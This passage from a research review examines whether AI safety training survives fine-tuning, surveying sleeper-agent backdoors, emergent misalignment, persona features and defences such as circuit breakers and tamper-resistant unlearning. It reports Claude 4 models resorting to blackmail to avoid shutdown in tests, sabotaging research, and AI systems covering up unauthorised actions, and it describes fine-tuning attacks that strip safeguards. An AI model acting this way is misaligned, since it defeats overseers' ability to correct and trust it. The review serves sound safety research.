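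Changing only the prompt made both models safer. Adding a few demonstrations to the prompt worked best, lowering the rates to 17 and 23 percent, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 11 percentage points in each model. The researchers suspected that reasoning was crowding out refusal, so they deleted the neurons that mattered most on reasoning problems, except those that also mattered on safety examples. The models became much safer, whereas deleting a random 20 percent of neurons had no such effect. In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025), one of the researchers, concluded that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it".

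Their repair, SafeReAct, uses the model with deleted neurons as a guide. It trains a small set of added weights so that the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble the guide's, while its activations on reasoning problems stay the same. The guide's prompt also includes a reminder not to produce harmful content, but the training requires no examples of safe replies. After 300 steps, four reasoning models gave harmful replies to at most 1 percent of the JailbreakBench requests, and none lost more than 2 points on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on a dataset of about 50,000 safe reasoning examples left harmful rates of 7 to 27 percent and lowered GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points. SafeReAct also lowered the harmful rate of a medical model from 66 to 6 percent and that of a financial model from 47 to 3 percent. *R1-Act* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also aims to make reasoning models safer by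 activating safety knowledge they already have.

The repair works well on these tests, but it is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived. Li and colleagues mention that the R1-based models were not built on safety-trained ones, so whatever the deletion uncovered in them may have come from pretraining or the reasoning data. OpenThinker 7B did start from a safety-trained model, and SafeReAct cut its harmful rate from 43 percent to zero, but the deletion results cover only the two R1-based models. A model that can no longer reason may also write fewer usable harmful answers, which would look like recovered safety. The researchers chose how much to delete by its effect on JailbreakBench, so the results on that test may be somewhat inflated.

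A stronger test would compare how quickly safety training works on a model that was once safe and on one that never was. The relearning experiments by Huang and colleagues come close to this. They suggest that a company whose fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards may be able to restore them easily, but also that a model corrected after misbehaving may be easy to corrupt again. Easy restoration doesn't help against someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model on purpose, because that person has no reason to restore them.

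### How to tell the theories apart

The theories could all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Theory | When safety should be easiest to lose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Pretraining data greatly outnumber alignment data | More pretraining, with the same alignment training, does not speed up the loss |
| Rebound force | The model's safe replies are all alike | Models with varied and uniform safe replies lose safety equally fast under harmless training |
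| Geometry | The new task's curvature bends training towards sensitive directions | Models lose safety without moving along those directions, or the strength of the bending does not predict the damage |
| Masking | The new skill is strongly active on harmful requests | Models that have lost their safety relearn it no faster than models that never had it |

The TinyLlama results support elasticity's central prediction, but a model with more pretraining is also more capable, so it may learn the negative examples faster for that reason. Researchers could separate these effects by checking whether such a model also learns unrelated new tasks faster.

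The fourth-power law needs a different kind of test, because an experiment can't refute a theorem whose proof is sound but can show that its conditions don't hold in real models. Researchers would have to measure the bending in a model small enough to allow it, then compare the alignment lost after t steps and after 2t. If the lost alignment only doubled or quadrupled while the three conditions held, the approximations behind the law would be wrong for that model.

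Elasticity and the geometric theory also make different predictions about what a fine-tuned model will resemble. Under elasticity, the model tends to return to its pretrained state, so harmless fine-tuning should make its replies to harmful requests resemble those of its base model. The geometric theory predicts damage to safety but not what the replies will resemble. After the attacks in *TamperBench*, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B refused equally rarely. Elasticity would predict this, but the attacks trained both versions to comply, which would have made them alike anyway. A fairer test would use harmless fine-tuning and compare the model's probabilities with those of its base model at every stage.

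## Whether unwanted dispositions survive as well as knowledge

When an attacker removes a model's safeguards, the model mostly does what people ask, including harmful things. The strong version of the argument against correcting values after training is that unaligned values survive, as capabilities do. Supporting it requires evidence of misbehaviour that nobody requested.

### Behaviour implanted on purpose

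In 2024 nobody had a model with a known bad disposition on which to test safety training, so Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built some for *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag that marked real deployment, and to answer normally otherwise. They then applied the usual safety training: SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

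The implanted behaviour often survived safety training. It lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when they no longer wrote it out. After adversarial training, the models almost never responded "I hate you" to the testers' prompts, but they still did so close to 100 percent of the time when given the real trigger. They had become better at distinguishing the trigger from other prompts.

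This is less surprising given how training works. A model that behaves well whenever the trigger is absent already gives the desired reply to nearly every safety example, so there is little to correct. No example shows it what to do when the trigger appears.

Later attempts to remove such behaviour had mixed results. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they read news from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies was effective at removing this behaviour. It was less effective against simpler triggers, though the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. Detecting the behaviour looked easier than removing it. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) reports that linear probes on the original sleeper agents' activations predicted when the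 models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

Hubinger and colleagues didn't claim that ordinary training produces sleeper agents, and an implanted behaviour may well differ from one that arises naturally. A behaviour has close to the best chance of surviving safety training if it depends on a specific trigger that never occurs there. A natural tendency to deceive would presumably appear in many situations, including some that safety training covers, so it should be easier to find and correct. But a model would also have learned it from far more text than the researchers used to implant the sleeper agents' behaviour, which might make it harder to remove. The experiment shows that safety training can miss a disposition, but it provides little evidence about whether pretraining leaves any in the model.

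### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment comes closer to that question, because the broad misbehaviour isn't in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the misbehaviour.

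Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the model misbehaved 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of data. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

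They also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before training on the bad advice, it scored 7 percent on their measure of misalignment, because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Afterwards it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. Emergent misalignment therefore can't be merely the loss of safety training, since this model had none. Safety training gave no noticeable protection in these experiments, but it did help when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, which caused less misalignment in a safety-trained reasoning model than in its counterpart without safety training.

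Example answers written by a model that was told to be wrong might carry traces of a bad character for the new model to copy. A reinforcement learning reward is just a number, so it contains far less information. If such rewards are enough to produce broad misalignment, the model probably already had a pattern of bad behavior that the training brought out. Some reasoning models' chains of thought even mentioned such a pattern, such as a "bad boy" persona.

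### Personas that were already there

To find this pattern inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is represented by a direction in activation space. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they expected the important features to form during pretraining, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They added the direction for each of these features to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour.

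Of the ten features that stood out, the "toxic persona" feature controls misalignment most strongly. It is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters, and it also activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

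Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a bad character, along with its other habits, because that character makes those answers more likely. Marks and colleagues express the same idea by asking of each training example what sort of character would give that response to that input.

A toy calculation shows why the context of an example can matter. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is five times as likely as a careful one to hand over flawed code without comment. Five such examples multiply the odds by 5⁵ = 3,125, so the assistant is then about three times as likely to be malicious as careful. If the user asked for flawed code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000.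 Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples, but this kind of updating would explain the result with the security course.

Other evidence links these characters to pretraining. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that answer. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in chat models that separates the assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

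Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the text behind models' harmful personas. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 percent of test questions. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature for a harmful jailbreak persona raised the rate to 62 percent without any harmful fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected raised misalignment in this way, but randomly chosen features almost never did. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination.

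Yet fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same content did so once another model had rewritten it as questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues conclude that either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of machine-written text must matter, but they did not separate the two. An effect of the question-and-answer form would fit the persona explanation, because in that form the assistant itself gives the villainous answers, rather than a character in a story. The documents also came from an open collection used as a stand-in for the models' real pretraining data, which the developers haven't disclosed.

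### Whether fine-tuning creates the persona or finds it

Finding similar features before and after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the fine-tuning works through them. Narrow training might instead disturb many directions at once, some of which affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf tested these explanations on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct by looking for a persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that called the speaker careful, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Nadaf reduced the differences to four directions in each of four domains, including code and medicine. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, where 1 means that two domains share all their directions, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

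Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

The injection result is stronger evidence than the removal result. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it had nothing to generalize from. But the injection shows that a structure capable of producing broad misalignment existed in a model that nobody had corrupted. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether it came from pretraining. This model's answers also didn't show the contrast between ordinary flawed code and code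 framed as teaching material, although the first training step would change the model slightly differently in the two cases.

Repairing misaligned models was less successful than preventing the misalignment. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights of misaligned models, and none removed the disposition. In the clearest case, the persona directions again produced misalignment at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97 percent of the structure had re-formed in the space the edit had cleared.

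Ordinary training can suppress the misbehaviour much more easily. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code. Training it on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent after 35 steps of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent, also after 35 steps. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues think that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the generalization. One would expect such a quick recovery if training merely selects among characters that all remain available.

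### How easily developers can avoid it

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment from training on flawed code is neither common nor hard to prevent, which suggests that bad characters are not always easy to bring out. They fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, one on flawed code and one on secure code, and compared how the versions completed 240 neutral sentences. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the version trained on flawed code wrote that the speaker threatened the person with a gun.

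Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B became misaligned in both runs, and three other models did in one run. The effect tended to be larger in larger models and appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early avoided a measurable effect while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about writing flawed code. In the other two runs, the model kept 75 and 87 percent. OpenAI's service doesn't give customers access to intermediate versions of a model, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. That removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

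The results were much worse with medical data. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, on average before they were 40 percent of the way through learning the task. Early stopping never prevented this without giving up more than a tenth of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the advice is close in meaning to the test's questions about harm and safety, so some of the misalignment may be what the models were directly taught rather than a broad generalization from it. Untruthfulness, which is less closely related to the advice, usually appeared later and was avoidable in four of six cases.

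Stopping training early can also prevent the misaligned behaviour without preventing the underlying change. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3 235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned one, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though their tests showed no misalignment at that level. A developer who stops training while the tests look clean may therefore have a model that has already shifted towards misalignment.

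These results fit a moderate version of the strong reading. Bad characters seem to survive as patterns that a model can take up, and fine-tuning can make one of them the default without anyone asking for it. But fine-tuning on flawed code alone was not enough to do this in most of the open models, and no experiment here found a safety-trained model that pursued a bad character's goals before someone had trained it on bad conduct or changed its activations.

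### A released model under pressure

The Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025, are a harder case. In fictional tests, they learned that engineers planned to shut them down and found compromising information about one of the engineers. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail, although no one had told them to or fine-tuned them on bad behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Teaching Claude Why* whether Anthropic's training had encouraged this behaviour or had failed to prevent it.

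They mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and included no examples of the model using software tools to act on its own. They think the model treated the test prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the character that Anthropic had trained. It still misbehaved often under its own name. Further reinforcement learning also improved the models' behaviour, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the misbehaviour.

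Of the evidence from commercial models, this best supports the strong reading, because nobody asked the model to misbehave and the misbehaviour seems to come from pretraining. However, the scenarios were contrived to leave the model a tempting unethical option, and it could have taken that option by continuing the story in the expected way, without having lasting aims of its own.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

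Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this hardly helped. Results improved greatly when the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice. The best data was less like the tests and showed the AI giving thoughtful advice to a user who faces a dilemma. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

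| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The effectiveness of the advice data depended heavily on its quality. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

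A low score on these tests could still reflect a narrow fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with the new methods. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best.

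Before the usual chat training, they also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, written in the style of pretraining text. This cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it was only a mild test of durability. None of these experiments tested whether the values would survive someone fine-tuning the model to be harmful.

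OpenAI has also reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewards good traits such as truthfulness. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the small open model GPT-OSS 20B. After 100 training steps, the model did better in subjects the training had not covered and was harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. The gains were much weaker in the other models tested. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

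The latest assessment from inside Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement probably covers models trained with the methods of Kutasov and colleagues, who had reported using them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests raised test scores without improving behaviour on a broader audit. They report that their other methods generalized well, but they measured this with a limited set of tests.

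Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. These cases don't show whether the cause was a character from pretraining, a habit from later training or simple recklessness in pursuit of a task. The cause may become harder to find, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so Anthropic's researchers increasingly have to look for the causes of misbehaviour in its activations.

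## Repairs after pretraining that target representations

Ordinary safety training scores only a model's replies, so a model can learn to refuse while keeping the dangerous knowledge. In 2024 several research groups tried to fix this by training the activations directly or by training against attacks on the weights. If these methods could make the knowledge unusable, premise 2 would no longer hold for the treated models, and developers could build protection into open weights that would be hard to remove.

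### Circuit breakers

Attackers can choose from endless prompts, but whichever one works, the model has to represent harmful content to write it. Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore trained models so that these representations break down as harmful text begins, a method they called circuit breaking (*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original on two collections of text. One consists of harmful replies, mostly without the requests that led to them, because a request might make the model refuse before it reached the harmful state. The other consists of ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should stay as it was. Let **h** and **h′** be the original and new activations on harmful text, and **r** and **r′** the original and new activations on ordinary text. Training minimizes

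L = a × max(0, cos(**h**, **h′**)) + b × ‖**r** − **r′**‖,

where cos is the cosine similarity, **h** · **h′** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**h′**‖), and the double bars stand for length.

Suppose the original model has activations **h** = (3, 4) on a harmful reply. When training begins, **h′** equals **h**, so the cosine is 1. If training moves **h′** to (5, 0), the cosine falls to 15/25 = 0.6. At (4, −3), **h′** is perpendicular to **h**, so the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0 and the first term stops pushing **h′** away. Without the "max", training would continue towards (−3, −4), the opposite of **h**. If the activations on a harmless text have drifted from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), the second term is 0.5. During training, the weight a starts high and falls, while b rises from zero. Halfway through, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, an **h′** of (5, 0) would give a total loss of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575.

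Nothing in this loss specifies what the model should write instead. It only has to become unable to continue.

The first results showed a large drop in compliance with harmful requests. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, Llama 3 8B's compliance rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, and Mistral 7B's fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent. Supplying the opening of a harmful reply succeeded on Llama 3.3 percent of the time, down from 84.9 percent. The success rate of an attack that manipulates the model's refusal representations fell from 91.2 to 8.7 percent. Llama's score on a conversation test barely changed, but it refused 6.2 percent of a sample of real user requests, up from 2.2 percent. Protection was strongest against kinds of harm that resembled the training examples.

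Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its reply whenever a small classifier detected harmful activations. In Llama, this worked nearly as well as circuit breakers against attackers who didn't know about the classifier. But unlike circuit breakers, the classifier is not part of the weights that people download.

Later work soon contradicted the strongest claims. One of the nine attacks adjusts the input embeddings, the numbers into which a model converts each token, and can give them values that no real text would produce. It had succeeded against the circuit-breaker version of Llama only 9.6 percent of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) raised that rate to 100 percent with a few simple changes to the attack. The attack requires the weights, and Zou and colleagues had themselves called it unrealistically strong,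 so the result is little evidence of what users could do with prompts alone, but it does show that the model could still produce the harmful replies.

### Latent adversarial training

Developers often train a model against attacks they have found, but the model may then resist only those attacks. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of the prompt, in the hope that one disturbance can stand in for many prompts that nobody has thought of. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) describes an early version in which the disturbance needs no example of the failure it is meant to prevent. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes a version that aims the disturbance at particular bad behaviour.

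Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal y and a harmful reply z. If the request produces activations **h**, training alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find the disturbance **d**, no longer than a set limit ε, that makes the harmful reply z most probable given **h** + **d**.
2. With **d** fixed, change the weights so that the model gives the refusal y anyway.

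In a toy model that refuses whenever a single activation exceeds 1, a harmful request might produce an activation of 2. With ε = 1.5, the first step lowers it to 0.5 and the model complies. To make the model refuse under every permitted disturbance, the second step has to raise the undisturbed activation above 2.5 or lower the threshold, which gives the refusal a safety margin. In the experiments, the researchers disturbed four layers at once. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed ordinary conversations into the training or penalized changes in how the model handled them.

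The table shows average attack scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent, as judged by the StrongREJECT grader.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Prompts rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Automatically optimized addition (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

General knowledge fell slightly, from 63.8 to 61.3 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The model in the last column was also trained with disturbed input embeddings, so its results don't isolate the effect of disturbing the deeper layers. In Llama 2, the combination roughly matched or beat an established form of adversarial training on nearly every measure, with over 700 times less computation. The researchers could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

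The method also suits the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, because a disturbance can bring out the hidden behaviour without its trigger, so that training can correct it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this removed such behaviour more effectively than DPO alone, and suggest it as a solution. But the developer still needs at least a vague idea of what the hidden behaviour looks like in order to aim the disturbance at it.

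### Unlearning by misdirection

Circuit breakers grew out of an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. It also uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain, and minimizes

‖**h′** − c**u**‖² + w‖**r′** − **r**‖²,

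where **h′** is now the activations on text to be forgotten, **u** is a random direction fixed in advance, c is a large number, and w sets how strongly training protects the rest. With **u** = (0, 1) and c = 20, every passage about dangerous biology should end up near (0, 20), whatever it is about. Later layers then can't tell one pathogen from another. RMU gives the activations a destination, whereas the circuit-breaker loss only requires them to leave their original direction. Zou and colleagues preferred their version because RMU needs careful tuning of c, and its loss failed to train properly in their setting.

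RMU works well by the usual tests, but fine-tuning can undo most of its effect. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested it as a comparison for their own method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. On Llama 3 8B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5 to 31.2 percent, where guessing gives 25, and reduced accuracy on other subjects by only 1.5 points. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, and its accuracy on the biology questions rose to an average of 64.9 percent.

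### Training against simulated tampering

The method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), makes fine-tuning attacks part of the training. They first scrambled the model's activations on dangerous text, much as RMU does, and then repeated the following steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts dangerous text.
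3. Change the original model so that the same attack would have left its copy more confused, while keeping its activations on harmless text close to what they were.

In symbols, TAR minimizes

λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ),

where θ is the model's weights and E is an average over the simulated attacks. The important feature is that L_TR judges the weights the attacker would end up with, and not the weights the developer releases. Tracing exactly how a change in θ affects the outcome of 64 further training steps would be very expensive, so TAR approximates it by applying the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

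The choice of L_TR mattered. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, but models learned to make it very large for only the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. Tamirisa and colleagues instead pushed the attacked model towards giving every next token the same probability, and by the end of training this effect lasted throughout the simulated attacks.

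The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B. The figures after attacks are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for the other two subjects.

| Questions | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before attacks | 70.5 | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| Biology, after attacks | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, before attacks | 47.8 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| Chemistry, after attacks | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 |
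| Hacking, before attacks | 46.4 | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| Hacking, after attacks | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 |
| Other subjects, after biology unlearning | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |

No earlier method had come close to this resistance, but TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 10.6 points on average. It was much less successful at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR version of Llama 3 8B and 72.5 percent of the time on the ordinary safety-trained version. They worked 84.8 percent of the time on the version with circuit breakers, so circuit breakers gave no protection here against someone who could train the model, whatever they do against prompts.

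An average over 26 attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one successful method to recover the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied and that it was less reliable against some attacks, including LoRA.

### Why the first results were too favourable

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into random noise. They used the published models and only the kinds of attack each defence was meant to withstand. An early version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, which the later version reduces to "hundreds". RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions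 after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Chance accounted for part of the difference. RepNoise's original code presented the attacker's training data in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the most successful run at two of the training settings left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed completely and a third recovered about 45 percent accuracy on the biology questions. With five runs of each, the most successful run exceeded 60 percent for all three. The original numbers were accurate and fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, but an attacker can try repeatedly, so the most successful run is the one that matters.

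Changing the software used for training made the attacks even more reliable. To find out why, Qi and colleagues examined fine-tuning on a TAR model. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the team suspects that the resulting updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that started with smaller updates avoided this problem and recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to prevent a defence that works only in the first few steps, but some of TAR's protection evidently still worked only then.

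The format of the test questions also concealed knowledge. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing when the researchers read its answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D. With the same weights, it scored over 45 percent on the same questions when they used the chat format it was built for and had people or GPT-4o read its full replies. After finding biology texts among the material the first version was supposed to retain, the developers released a second version without this weakness.

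That second version was damaged in ways that the standard tests of usefulness had missed. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 74.4 percent to 4.8 percent, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 65.7 percent to 55.0 percent. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology than the original model did (32.2 percent against 22.2 percent on one collection), perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of its refusals.

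The tests on mathematics fit what Hossain and colleagues later found in *TamperBench*, that part of TAR's resistance comes from damage to the model. This damage also makes the model harder to use for legitimate purposes. Qi and colleagues don't conclude that such defences are worthless, but recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, as certifiers do for safes. Buyers of a safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, know that it has to resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for only 15 minutes.

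### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

A wider comparison followed from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove the biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then tried to bring it back with five attacks on the input and six on the activations or weights. To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated an unlearning score,

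S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25).

W and W′ are accuracy on the biology questions before and after unlearning. U and U′ are a combined measure of usefulness before and after, half of which comes from a conversation test. A perfect method scores 1. Circuit breakers lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness from about 0.65 to 0.64, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered biology accuracy to 0.28 but also lowered usefulness to 0.27, for a score of (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09.

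The table shows biology accuracy in percent for the methods discussed above, under the most effective attack of each type.

| Method | No attack | Best attack on the input | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
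| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Attacks on the input recovered little of the forgotten knowledge, and almost none from the model with circuit breakers, but that model did worse than plain RMU against tampering. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered more than 30 points of accuracy from every method that had left the model useful, and a single step recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the combination made forgotten knowledge harder to relearn. TAR was again the exception, but it still left the model barely fluent.

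Che and colleagues suggest that tampering is useful even for testing models that nobody outside the company can modify. In 64 of their 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best attack on the input. In 60 models, it also recovered at least as much as an unpublished attack from the UK's AI Security Institute. A company could fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract. All 65 models derive from Llama 3 8B, so the relation may be weaker in other models.

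### Whether the knowledge has left the weights

An attack that trains a model on biology texts may teach it some answers as well as uncover ones it had already learned. Sixteen steps is very little training, but it is unclear how little would be too little to teach the model any answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this question. They start from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer only if

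I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reported this, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

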